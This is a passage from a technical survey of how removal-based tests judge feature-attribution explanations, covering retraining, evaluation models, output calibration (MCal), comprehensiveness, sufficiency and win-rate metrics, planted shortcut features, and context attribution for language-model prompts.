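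Cai and colleagues tested this with integrated gradients, one of the three methods that had done worse than random removal. When they ranked features by the absolute value of their scores and removed the top 90%, accuracy fell 6% below the level for random removal. Similarly, in the original study, squaring the scores, which also discards the sign, made the three methods slightly better than random.

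The shape of the removed area also affects accuracy after retraining. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed random parts of bird photographs, either as scattered pixels or as a single rectangle. With half the area removed, retrained networks identified 71% of the birds when the missing pixels were scattered but only 28% when they formed a rectangle. With 90% removed, the figures were 62% and 5%. The random rectangle is therefore a much better explanation by ROAR's standard, even though neither way of choosing pixels uses the model.

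Song and colleagues then blurred the score maps of several attribution methods, which makes the highest-scoring pixels clump together. This improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. ROAR's bias toward clumped pixels may also partly explain why the two noise-based variants did so well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that those variants tended to remove whole objects.

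Song and colleagues also give an example in which an explanation that ignores the model gets the best possible result. Each input has two unrelated features, and the label always equals the first. If the first feature is removed, any retrained model can only guess. So when the original model uses only the second feature, a method that always picks the first does better than one that correctly picks the second.

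The position of the remaining pixels can also reveal the label, as the positions of the selected words can in Jacovi and Goldberg's text classifiers. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with L2X, a method that jointly trains one network to select pixels and another to classify the image from those pixels alone. On handwritten digits, L2X selected a single pixel per image and still classified 96% of the images correctly. The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, so its position must have encoded the label. A network retrained on such selections could also learn to infer the label from the pixel's position.

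This arrangement can also produce explanations that leave out a feature that determines which others matter. In an example from Jethani and colleagues, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk of death. The first network can use the blood test to select either the scan or the X-ray. The second network can use that selection to interpret the input it receives, so the explanation leaves out the blood test.

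### Evaluation models trained on random removals

To prevent such codes, Jethani and colleagues train a separate model, EVAL-X, to judge explanations. During its training, a coin toss decides whether each feature stays or goes, regardless of the input's content, so the pattern of gaps carries no information about the label. The training maximises the average of

log *q*(*y* | *x* with random features hidden)

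where *q* is the probability that EVAL-X gives to the correct label *y*. With enough data and a flexible enough model, *q* becomes the true probability of the label given the visible features. A researcher can then show EVAL-X only the features that an explanation selected. A pixel whose position encodes the digit would be of little use to it.

In practice, coin tosses almost never produce some of the inputs that EVAL-X has to evaluate. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and tossing a coin for each one nearly always leaves between 350 and 434 visible. An image with one visible pixel is therefore off-distribution for EVAL-X too.

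*F-Fidelity* (2024) avoids this by limiting how much it removes. It first fine-tunes the model (continues its training) on inputs with random parts missing, without using any explanation. To test an explanation, it removes only a random sample of the features the explanation marked, so the amount removed stays within the range covered by the fine-tuning. The paper checks the method on explanations made progressively worse with random noise, so the correct ranking is known. *F-Fidelity* recovered that ranking better than earlier measures on images, time series and text. This shows that the method can detect random noise in explanations, but they can also be wrong in other ways.

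Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked features instead of removing them, and retraining only the network's last layer. The earlier layers still extract the same patterns, which makes it harder for the new model to pick up features that the original ignored. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this is 100 times faster than full retraining. However, keeping features may be a less sensitive test, because all the attribution methods got similar results when Hooker and colleagues tried it with full retraining.

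### Training the model itself on ablated inputs

Hase and colleagues train the model they want to explain on ablated texts as well as full ones. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random, and give it the same label as the original. They choose the words at random because computing an explanation for every training text would take too much computation.

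When random words were removed from the input, the resulting BERT models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones at judging whether one sentence follows from another. On full texts, their accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

Training a model on texts with words removed, each keeping its original label, teaches it not to be confident without evidence. Fragments such as "a but film" come from both favourable and unfavourable reviews, so the model makes the smallest average error by giving "positive" a probability equal to the share of favourable reviews among such fragments. Feng and colleagues blamed the lack of such training for their models' overconfidence.

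Ideally, the retrained model therefore learns the probability of the label given the remaining words. Conditional replacement computes the same probability by averaging over many plausible replacements, but the retrained model needs only one run and no generator.

### Networks that skip missing parts

Some networks can leave out part of an input without replacing it. A vision transformer cuts an image into squares, turns each into a token and labels it with its position. A standard 224×224-pixel image gives 196 tokens, but the attention steps work with any number. Jain and colleagues removed squares by dropping their tokens, which kept their second network's predictions evenly spread. With the transformer, removing the top-ranked squares could also distinguish LIME's explanations from random ones.

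A convolutional network such as the ResNet-50 can't drop squares, because it slides small filters over a complete grid. Balasubramanian and Feizi therefore apply the mask inside the network. After each layer, they blank out the cells that correspond to the hidden region and fill the border with values from visible neighbours, so that the filters don't detect an artificial edge. This method kept the ResNet-50's predictions evenly spread when random squares were missing. They also argue that training a network on masked photographs is not enough to stop it from using the shape of the mask.

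Neither method requires retraining, but both require access to the network's internals. Dropping tokens removes the black squares, but if the transformer was trained only on complete images, a partial image is still unlike its training data.

### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues leave the whole network alone and correct its outputs. Their method, MCal, works as follows:

1. Run the model on many clean inputs and on ablated copies of them, and record the logits.
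2. For each pair, use the class predicted for the clean input as the target.
3. Find the linear correction that best recovers this target from the logits of the ablated copy.
4. Apply the correction whenever LIME, SHAP or a similar method runs the model.

If *z* is the list of logits for an ablated input, the corrected logits are *Wz* + *b*, where *W* is a table of weights and *b* a list of constants. For a pair whose clean input the model assigns to class *c*, the loss is

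log Σ exp(*w_k* · *z* + *b_k*) − (*w_c* · *z* + *b_c*)

The sum runs over all classes *k*, and *w_k* is the row of *W* for class *k*. The expression is the negative logarithm of the probability that the corrected model gives to class *c*. The fit minimises the average of this expression over all pairs.

This average is a convex function of *W* and *b*, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. Because the network is frozen, *z* is a fixed list of numbers, and each *w_k* · *z* + *b_k* is linear in *W* and *b*. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, subtracting a linear term keeps it convex, and so does averaging. A standard optimiser therefore approaches the best possible value of the loss from any starting point. Retraining a deep network has no such guarantee.

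However, convexity doesn't guarantee that the best linear correction works well. The correction has *m*² + *m* parameters for *m* classes, which is 20 for four classes and about a million for ImageNet's 1,000. Sridhar and colleagues warn that it can overfit when there are many classes. They tested it on medical datasets, not on ImageNet, where Jain and colleagues had found the maze and crossword predictions.

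They compared MCal with three other remedies, using the KL divergence between the classes predicted for clean and for ablated inputs. Lower is better.

| Data | Unmodified model | Other replacement | Retraining | Architecture | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
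| Exam questions (MedQA) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.0268 | 0.0009 |
| Exam questions (MedMCQA) | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| Patient records (PhysioNet) | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
| Breast cancer measurements | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal heart recordings | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

"Architecture" means blocking the transformers' attention to the missing parts and leaving table cells blank. It improved results a lot on MedQA but little on the medical images, and made them slightly worse on the brain scans. For tables, Sridhar and colleagues say both the unmodified model and the alternative replacement use column averages, so it is unclear why the two sets of results differ.

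MCal has the lowest divergence on seven of the eight datasets, although retraining nearly ties with it on the PhysioNet records. On the eighth, brain scans, retraining does 11 times better. The comparison gives MCal an advantage, because Sridhar and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each share of missing features (16 for images and 10 for text and tables) but retrained only one model per dataset to cover all the shares. A single correction usually did worse than retraining. A researcher with enough computing power could also train a separate model for each share.

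MCal also has an advantage on this measure because of how it is fitted. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each constant *b_k* is zero, so the corrected model's average probability for class *k* equals the share of clean inputs assigned to that class, at least on the data used for fitting. The divergence is based on counts of predicted labels instead of average probabilities, but the two are closely related.

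The accuracy results are more independent evidence. Sridhar and colleagues report that the correction improved accuracy at every share of missing features. Matching the overall frequencies could not have done this by itself, so the logits must still have contained useful information about the right class. This supports their view that much of the bias is superficial.

They also report better LIME and SHAP explanations for brain scans. They test this by keeping only the top-ranked features and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. But the corrected model is fitted to reproduce its clean predictions on ablated inputs, so its confidence should fall less even if the ranking is no better.

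For leave-one-out, the correction may have almost no effect, because Sridhar and colleagues apply the correction fitted for the nearest share of missing features. If an image is divided into 196 squares, removing one leaves 0.5% missing, and the nearest correction is the one for complete images. A researcher would have to fit another correction for single removals.

### Does MCal hide lost evidence?

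MCal is trained to match the clean prediction even when black patches cover the whole tumour, but this target does not by itself create false confidence. In the earlier example of 100 scans, 50 show a tumour and random patches completely hide 20 of those tumours. If the patches don't otherwise disturb the classifier, it gives the same output for all 70 scans without a visible tumour. Its clean prediction was "healthy" for 50 of them and "tumor" for 20, so the training loss is lowest when the corrected model gives each of the 70 a 71% probability of being healthy. An ideal reader would give the same probability.

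The divergence is a less reliable measure than the loss here. The ideal reader labels all 70 scans "healthy", which gives it a divergence of 0.082, higher than MCal's on any of the eight datasets. A divergence near zero therefore does not prove that a model handles lost evidence correctly.

MCal becomes inaccurate when the patches also disturb the classifier. Suppose the patches make the classifier give the same output for 15 of the 30 scans with a visible tumour as for the 70 scans without one. MCal receives only the output, so it has to treat all 85 scans alike. Since 35 of them had a clean prediction of "tumor", it gives each a 41% probability of a tumour. This is too high for the scans with nothing visible, where the ideal reader gives 29%, and much too low for the 15 in which the tumour is still visible. As a result, covering a tumour and covering empty background can have the same measured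 effect.

Effects also shrink when one class is common. If 90 of 100 scans show a tumour and the patches hide the tumour in 36 of them, then 46 scans have no visible tumour, but 36 of those 46 (78%) had one before patching. Completely hiding a tumour therefore lowers the classifier's predicted probability of a tumour only from about 100% to 78%. The 78% is a sensible guess about the patient, but an effect of 0.22 gives little idea of how much the classifier relied on seeing the tumour.

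### Which model do the scores describe?

Hase and colleagues object that EVAL-X evaluates explanations with a different model from the one that made the predictions. ROAR has the same limitation because it uses retrained networks. Hase and colleagues' own method avoids this problem only if the model trained on ablated inputs is the one people use. A developer can train the model this way from the start, with a small loss of accuracy. But if an auditor retrains a copy of a bank's existing model, the explanations describe the copy rather than the model the bank uses.

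The other remedies stay closer to the original model. A transformer that can drop tokens is identical to the original when no tokens are missing. MCal adds a correction to a frozen network, and Sridhar and colleagues intend people to use the corrected model for predictions too. If a bank keeps using the uncorrected model, an auditor can still use MCal but should report each effect with and without the correction.

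Two models that make the same decisions on complete inputs may rely on different features. Suppose the lender's model approves applicants with high incomes and ignores age. Suppose also that all the older applicants in its records have high incomes and all the young ones have low incomes. The lender then retrains the model on records with random entries left blank, and the model learns to use age when income is blank and income when age is blank. Its decisions on complete records stay the same, but removing either entry alone now changes nothing, so both leave-one-out effects are zero. Those zeros are accurate for the retrained model, which can decide from either entry, but they don't show that the original model relied entirely on income.

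## How much does the result depend on the way of removing?

Researchers usually judge an explanation by removing inputs again. They take the words or pixels that it ranks highest, remove them all at once and see how far the model's score falls. This drop is the explanation's *comprehensiveness*. A second measure, *sufficiency*, is the drop when the model receives only the top-ranked features:

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the top features)

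sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(the top features alone)

An explanation does well if the probability of the model's prediction falls a lot without the explanation's words (high comprehensiveness) and falls little with only those words (low sufficiency). Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, give the example "I like this movie. The acting is great." A classifier gives the full review a 0.7 probability of being positive, and 0.4 without the words in the explanation, so the comprehensiveness is 0.3. If those words alone scored 0.65, the sufficiency would be 0.05.

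These tests are still in regular use. In 2026, Shilpika and colleagues used sufficiency and a similar deletion test to compare their token scores with occlusion and LIME. Like leave-one-out, both tests need a replacement rule, and the choice of rule can determine which explanation scores best.

### Judging removal by more removal

If an explanation is a single word, its comprehensiveness is that word's leave-one-out effect. If the test removes that word by deleting it, no method can beat leave-one-out with deletion, because leave-one-out picks the word whose deletion lowers the model's score most. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that such a test measures how similar two attribution methods are, not whether either is faithful.

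The table compares three methods on a BERT sentiment classifier: leave-one-out with deletion, marginalising with BERT, and HEDGE, which scores a phrase by replacing all the other words with padding tokens. The first two columns give the average drop in probability after removing the 20% of words ranked most important. The last column comes from a test that pads the unimportant words instead. Higher is better in every column.

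| Method | Top words deleted | Top words replaced by BERT | Unimportant words padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marginalising | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method wins the test that removes words in its own way, although marginalising wins by only 0.013.

The same thing can happen with images. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three attribution methods on handwritten digits. When they filled the removed pixels with blur instead of random noise, one method moved from last place to first. Both fillers are common, so a researcher could pick the one that favours their own method without breaking any convention. Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking methods across many settings instead of one.

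The circularity is harmless if the test measures what someone wants to know, such as which words an editor can delete without changing the output. Hase and colleagues search directly for the set of words with the best score. Their simplest search tries random sets and keeps the best. With the same amount of compute, it beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. But a set chosen for its score under one replacement rule may score well because of how the model reacts to that rule.

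Hsia and colleagues show that scores can change greatly even when the explanations do not. They modified a film review classifier to detect reviews with words removed and set the probability for those reviews to 0 or 1, whichever improves the score. For one kind of explanation, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and explanations for full reviews stayed the same. Even explanations made of random words reached 0.65. An ordinary classifier may also react to signs that words were removed, though few developers would build such a detector.

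### Which rule preserves accuracy best?

Hase and colleagues compared five replacement rules on BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related model. They trained ten copies of each to judge the sentiment of film reviews and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Then they removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Every rule removed the same tokens, so the researchers took a larger fall in accuracy as a sign that a rule produces less familiar inputs.

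Blocking attention and using mask tokens preserved accuracy best. The largest lead of the better of the two over the third-best rule ranged from 1.6 to 5.5 points, depending on the model and task. On film reviews, replacing tokens with zeros left BERT up to 10.5 points less accurate than using mask tokens. Marginalising was often more than 10 points worse than the best rule, even though it is meant to avoid unnatural inputs.

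Accuracy is an imperfect test of whether inputs are unfamiliar to the model, because it can also fall when a replacement adds misleading evidence. If a generator turns "a slow but wonderful film" into "a slow but dull film", the new sentence is natural and a classifier is right to label it negative. That label still counts as an error because the original review was positive.

However, with a perfect generator and classifier, marginalising would solve this problem by averaging over many replacements, and no other rule could be more accurate. A gap of 10 points therefore suggests that something else went wrong. Perhaps the generator had to invent most of a sentence, or the average included too few samples. The result is evidence against marginalising in practice for large removals, but it provides little evidence about replacing a single word.

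The ranking of removal rules also depends on the model. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested explanations of GPT-2, an early text-generating language model, on 100 film reviews. When they deleted the other words, the words ranked highest by one method preserved the prediction better than random words 60% of the time. When they replaced the other words with unknown-word or padding tokens, this share fell to 13%. They concluded that such tokens break models of this kind and did not use them in their main tests.

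Hase and colleagues' other remedy, training the model on ablated texts, almost erased the differences in accuracy between rules, but it made many explanations score worse. In the sentence-pair task, their random search could find a few words that made an ordinary model slightly more confident than the full text did. In models trained on ablated texts, even the best words it found left confidence 15 points lower than the full text did. They explain that it is easier to find words that push a model's confidence to an extreme when the input is unfamiliar. An explanation may therefore score well because the model handles unfamiliar inputs badly.

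The ranking of the methods also changed. Anchors, which looks for words that determine the prediction regardless of the rest of the text, beat LIME on sufficiency by 8 points in the ordinary models but lost to it by 4 points in the adapted ones.

### Comparing explanations with random words

Removing any large part of a text tends to disturb a model, so a large drop isn't by itself evidence of a good explanation. Basu and Chakraborty therefore compare each explanation with random sets of the same size. They keep the chosen words, remove the rest and calculate what share of the original score survives:

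(*s*(kept words) − *s*(empty input)) / (*s*(full input) − *s*(empty input))

Here *s* is the model's score for the predicted label. A value of 1 means the kept words preserve the whole score, and 0 means they do no better than an empty input. The explanation's *win rate* is the share of random sets that it beats.

In one example, a classifier gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive and an empty input 0.50. The explanation consists of the words "gorgeous" and "seductive". One rule deletes the other words, and the second replaces them with words that come from other texts and don't point to a label.

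| | Deletion | Words from other texts |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | gorgeous seductive | gorgeous a seductive an |
| Probability of "positive" | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Share of the score kept | 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79 | 0.11 / 0.28 = 0.39 |
| Win rate against 50 random sets | 92% | 68% |

The second rule is a form of independent replacement. Basu and Chakraborty call it an in-distribution alternative to deletion, but "gorgeous a seductive an" is hardly more natural than "gorgeous seductive".

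They applied the method to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The four tasks were judging short film reviews, judging long film reviews, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting news by topic. One type of explanation ranked tokens by the model's attention weights, and the other ranked them by gradients. Both kept the top 20% of tokens.

Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55% as positive evidence. For the attention explanations, changing the removal rule moved the result across this threshold in 5 of 28 cases.

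| Model and task | Deletion | Words from other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1, long reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek, short reviews | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| GPT-2, short reviews | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| LFM2, news topics | 57.0% | 51.1% |

In the first case, the type of explanation that looks better also depends on the rule. The gradient explanation had a win rate of about 83% under both rules, slightly below attention when words were deleted and far above it when they were replaced. The increase for long reviews may occur because deleting 80% of a long text damages it badly, while replacing words at least preserves its length.

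Most changes were smaller. In half of the 28 cases, the two win rates were less than 3 points apart, and three of the five reversals involved changes of 6 to 8 points near the dividing line. The choice of rule usually mattered little in this study, but a researcher using only one rule could not have identified the cases where it mattered a lot.

When words were deleted, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and explanation had win rates below 50%, so the chosen words did worse than random ones. Fourteen of these were gradient explanations, which often ranked a word such as "a" above the adjectives. But nine of the 18 had win rates between 45% and 50%, and several of the study's margins of error are 4 or 5 points, so those nine may be no better or worse than random.

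A result that looks excellent can fail when compared with random sets. In a separate test on steps of written reasoning, one comprehensiveness score was 0.95, close to the maximum, but the win rate against random sets was only 19%. Across 120 such combinations, the raw score and the win rate led to different verdicts on comprehensiveness in 44% of cases, and the raw score was the favourable one in 92% of those.

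Deleting the same number of words can still disrupt the text by different amounts. If an explanation tends to pick neighbouring words, deleting the rest leaves a readable phrase, while keeping a random set leaves fragments. The explanation could score better for that reason alone, so the random sets should also match it in how scattered the words are.

### Planting the features

A win rate still doesn't show whether an explanation is right, because nobody knows which words the model used. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) solved this problem by inserting artificial words into film reviews and online comments and making those words determine the label, whatever the text said. BERT models trained on a mixture of ordinary and altered texts classified at least 99.7% of new altered texts correctly. Models trained only on ordinary texts did no better than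 chance on them, so the models trained on the mixture must have relied on the inserted words.

In the simplest version, a single word determined the label. In the others, two words determined it, either because one counted only when the other was present or because their order mattered. The table shows the share of planted words that LIME ranked at the top for short film reviews, using 3,000 ablated copies of each review.

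| What LIME puts in place of a word | One word | Word and companion | Two words in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-word token | 98% | 88% | 77% |
| Mask token | 98% | 62% | 78% |
| Nothing (deletion) | 94% | 63% | 65% |

A method that always found one word of a pair and missed the other would score 50% on the pairs. LIME was therefore reliable for single words under every rule, but it often missed one word of a pair. On long reviews, deletion did slightly better than the other rules for both kinds of pair, so no rule was best throughout.

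Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown-word token often worked better than the mask token because it had appeared in the classifiers' training data for the task. The numbers come from a single training run, so small differences may not mean much. A measure based on the size of the gradient found 87% to 100% of the planted words in BERT without removing anything, but in an older type of network it often found only one word of a pair.

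An input that has no influence is easier to recognise. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) planted irrelevant material in prompts for models that work with code. A Shapley method based on removal gave this material a median score of 0, while random scoring gave it 0.13 to 0.18. But a language model that guessed the scores gave it 0.01 to 0.02, so this test is fairly easy to pass.

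Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set a network's weights by hand in *AttributionLab*, because training leaves some doubt about what a model uses. The network counts the pixels of certain colours on a very dark grey background, and every coloured pixel matters equally. Occlusion passed their test when it covered pixels with exactly the background colour, but failed when it used black, which is only slightly darker.

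They also built a version that reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours. With both networks, they ranked attribution methods twice, first by how well the methods found the coloured pixels and then by the usual removal tests. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean that the order was the same, and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated.

| Removal test | Ordinary version | Version that reacts to unfamiliar colours |
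|---|---|---|
| Add pixels, most important first | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Remove pixels, most important first | 0.61 | 0.47 |

The first test became almost worthless as a guide to which method was best. Neither was very accurate even without the added reaction.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, gave one copy of a language model the false fact that the singer Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both copies then answer that she is not a singer, but for different reasons. A good test of written explanations should give a higher score to the reason that matches the fact each copy was given. One test replaces the explanation with dots and measures how far the model's answer shifts. On such questions, it scored the right reason higher 82% of the time for one model and only 28% for another, where guessing would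 give 50%. Paraphrasing the explanation, which keeps the text natural, was the most reliable test, but it beat guessing in only 5 of 8 comparisons.

### What does agreement between rules prove?

Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two removal rules, comparing each with random removals, and treating disagreement between the rules as uncertainty. This is easy to do for leave-one-out. In the earlier film review, the effect of "wonderful" ranged from 0.20 with marginalising to 0.60 with deletion, and a careful report would give both figures. It would also compare them with the effect of deleting any other single word, which changed the score by at most 0.05. For a passage in a long prompt, it would compare the effect with that of removing other passages of about the same length.

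All the removal rules could be wrong in the same direction, so the range of their results is not a margin of error. Disagreement between rules also doesn't always reflect uncertainty. Independent and conditional replacement measure different things when features are correlated, so their results can differ even when both are accurate.

Basu and Chakraborty checked whether agreement is a reliable sign. In four short reviews, the gradient explanation picked an unimportant word such as "a", and its win rate was 0% under both rules. For two explanations they regard as faithful, the win rate was above 77% under both rules. This is thin support, because they offer no separate evidence that those two explanations were right. They identified the four bad ones by what seems sensible to people, although their own data showed no correlation between the words people chose as important and the win rates.

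Different removal methods can also agree because they share a flaw. When two sentences in a prompt both state the answer, removing one at a time can give each an effect of zero, whether it is deleted, masked or rewritten, because the other sentence still states the answer.

The second version of the hand-built network is an even clearer example. It reacts in the same way to every unfamiliar colour, so covering a pixel with black, white or bright pink produces exactly the same output. All three results include the same disturbance, which a researcher would discover only by covering the pixel with the background colour instead.

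Agreement between removal methods is stronger evidence when the methods have different weaknesses. For example, if a word has a large effect under both deletion and marginalisation, broken grammar alone can't explain the result.

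## What does removal show about language models' prompts and reasoning?

A language model may answer a question with dozens of documents in its prompt, and a user may want to know which of them led to a particular claim. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem *context attribution*. Context attribution looks for the text that caused the model to make a claim, whereas a citation points to text that supports the claim. For example, a sentence that the model misread may have caused a claim without supporting it.

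The simplest method is leave-one-out with deletion, scored by the log-probability of the answer the model already gave.

### Scoring the old answer or writing a new one

Scoring the old answer is fast, because a model can score a finished text in one pass but has to write a new one token by token. However, the score depends on the exact words. Suppose the model wrote "it turns blue above 400 degrees" with all the documents in its prompt, but would write "it becomes blue when heated past 400°C" without one of them. Removing that document makes the old answer much less probable, although the model still gives the same information.

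Keeping the model's answer fixed can also hide an input's influence. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a document gives a man's year of birth and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Their method looks for the source of the second sentence by scoring it with the first still in place. Deleting the document barely changes this score, because the model can work out the age from its own first sentence. The document's influence appears only in the score of the first sentence.

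If the model wrote a new answer without the document, both sentences could change. A new answer therefore reflects a source's total effect, including the part that passes through earlier sentences of the answer. But the researcher needs many samples and some way to compare their meaning. A practical compromise is to use the old answer to find a few influential sources, then remove those and let the model answer again.

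### Cutting the cost

Leave-one-out on a prompt of 98 sentences takes 99 runs. ContextCite needs only 32, because it tests many sentences at once, as LIME does:

1. For each sentence in the prompt, toss a coin to decide whether to keep or delete it. Do this 32 times to get 32 shortened prompts.
2. Compute the probability of the original answer under each shortened prompt and convert it to log-odds.
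3. Fit a weighted sum that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. The fitting method, the lasso, sets most of the weights to zero.
4. Use each sentence's weight as its attribution score.

Although 32 results would not normally be enough to determine 98 weights, the method works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. If *k* of the *d* sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly with *k* × log *d*, so going from 100 sentences to 200 raises it by only about 15%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that the method takes 32 times as much compute as writing the answer.

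The weights describe prompts with about half of the sentences missing, so they are not leave-one-out effects. They predict the model's probabilities on such prompts well. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested ContextCite on three models and three datasets. Its predictions for random deletions had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.97 with the actual probabilities. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the weighted sum to fail when many sources contain the same information. They advise users to check the predictions against a few random deletions that were not used to fit the weights.

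AttriBoT, from Liu and colleagues, uses several shortcuts to approximate the leave-one-out effects themselves. They tested these shortcuts with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Shortcut | Saving | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the stored computation for all text before the removed passage | Half the computation in theory, 1.6 times faster in practice | Same effects, apart from rounding |
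| Remove whole paragraphs first, then test sentences only in the highest-scoring ones | On long prompts, up to roughly as many times faster as a paragraph has sentences | Correlation of 0.97 between a paragraph's effect and the sum of its sentences' effects |
| Let a related model with 8 billion parameters score the large model's answer | About 9 times less computation | Correlation of 0.94 with the large model's effects |
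| The same with 1 billion parameters | About 70 times less computation | Correlation of 0.88 |

Together, the shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. Scoring every passage then takes about a thirtieth as long as writing the answer.

The correlation of 0.97 comes from questions that require facts from several paragraphs. It shows that sentences within a paragraph rarely repeat or depend on one another, but it doesn't measure whether separate paragraphs do. If two paragraphs state the same fact, removing either may have no effect, and the search may discard both. A small model used in place of the large one also probably knows fewer facts, so it may depend on a document that the large model doesn't need.

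The method in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* has a cost that does not grow with the number of passages, under one assumption. Instead of deleting a passage, it gives each one a weight between 0 (fully present) and 1 (fully hidden) and reduces the model's attention to the passage accordingly. The score φ is then a smooth function of all the weights. The leave-one-out score for passage *i* is φ with that weight at 1 and the others at 0, which a Taylor series expresses as

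φ(all present) + first-order term + second-order term + …

A single run forwards and backwards through the network gives φ for the full prompt and the first-order terms for every passage. The method estimates the higher terms from random directions. Let *A* be the table of second-order terms, so that passage *i* needs the entry *A_ii*. If *g* is a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, then

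average of *g_i* × (*Ag*)_*i* = *A_ii*

because the products of different random numbers average to zero. One random direction gives an estimate for every passage at once, and averaging over several directions makes the estimates more accurate. The method handles the higher orders similarly, using complex numbers.

The assumption, called *stability*, is that the terms shrink quickly from one order to the next, however long the prompt is. The number of runs needed for a maximum error of ε is then proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε. The paper also proves that no method with access to the same kind of information can reduce this number by more than a constant factor. For ε = 0.01, the expression is about 215. Unless the constant of proportionality is small, the method therefore saves runs only on prompts with hundreds of passages, and each run takes more computation than an ordinary one.

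The only test used a model with 1 billion parameters and a prompt of 12 paragraphs, one of which contained the answer. The terms shrank over the first four orders, but only after the researchers set aside the paragraph with the answer and tested it separately. They call the experiments a proof of concept and note that 12 ordinary removals might have been faster. Whether stability holds for long prompts is an open question.

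### When the model already knows the answer

Deleting a document that names the capital of France should hardly affect a model's answer, because the model learned the name in training. Trinh and colleagues studied this by controlling which texts a model was fine-tuned on. They gave three models multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, and each question came with six relevant passages. Three passages came from texts on which they had fine-tuned a copy of the model, and three came from texts left out of that fine-tuning.

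The four attribution methods tested often ranked passages differently for the ordinary model and its fine-tuned copy. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and a third method based on the answer's probability also fell after fine-tuning. Trinh and colleagues consider this drop a failure because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score when the model learns the same fact.

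That is a reasonable requirement for a citation, but not for a test of what influenced the model. A model that has memorised a fact depends less on a passage that states it, so a lower score for that passage can be correct. Trinh and colleagues themselves write that a score applies to a combination of prompt and model.

They also tested whether the scores could be used to tell which passages came from the fine-tuning texts. The best method labelled 52% of them correctly, when guessing would give 50%. These near-chance results are unsurprising, because they used only questions that the fine-tuned copy could answer without any passages, so removing any one passage could easily leave the answer unchanged.

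If removing a source has no effect, that means only that this model did not need the source for this answer while the rest of the prompt was present. Finding out why takes more runs. The table gives invented probabilities of the right answer for a prompt with sources A and B.

| Situation | A and B | B only | A only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A states the answer | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
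| Both state the answer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Only B states the answer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The model knows the answer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Source A has a leave-one-out effect of zero in the last three rows, but those rows differ in the other columns. Trinh and colleagues use a similar set of four runs to judge attribution methods, with the highest-ranked passages in place of A.

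Even all four runs can't show whether a model took an answer from memory or from the prompt when both contained it. Changing the fact in the document helps a little. If the model repeats a false date from the document, it follows the document when the document conflicts with its memory, but it may still have relied on memory when the two agreed.

### Is a shortened prompt unnatural?

Language models are trained on web pages, forum posts and other text that is often incomplete, so a missing sentence should disrupt them less than a black square disrupts an image classifier. Removing one of several search results from a prompt should disrupt them even less, because a prompt with nine results looks as ordinary as one with ten.

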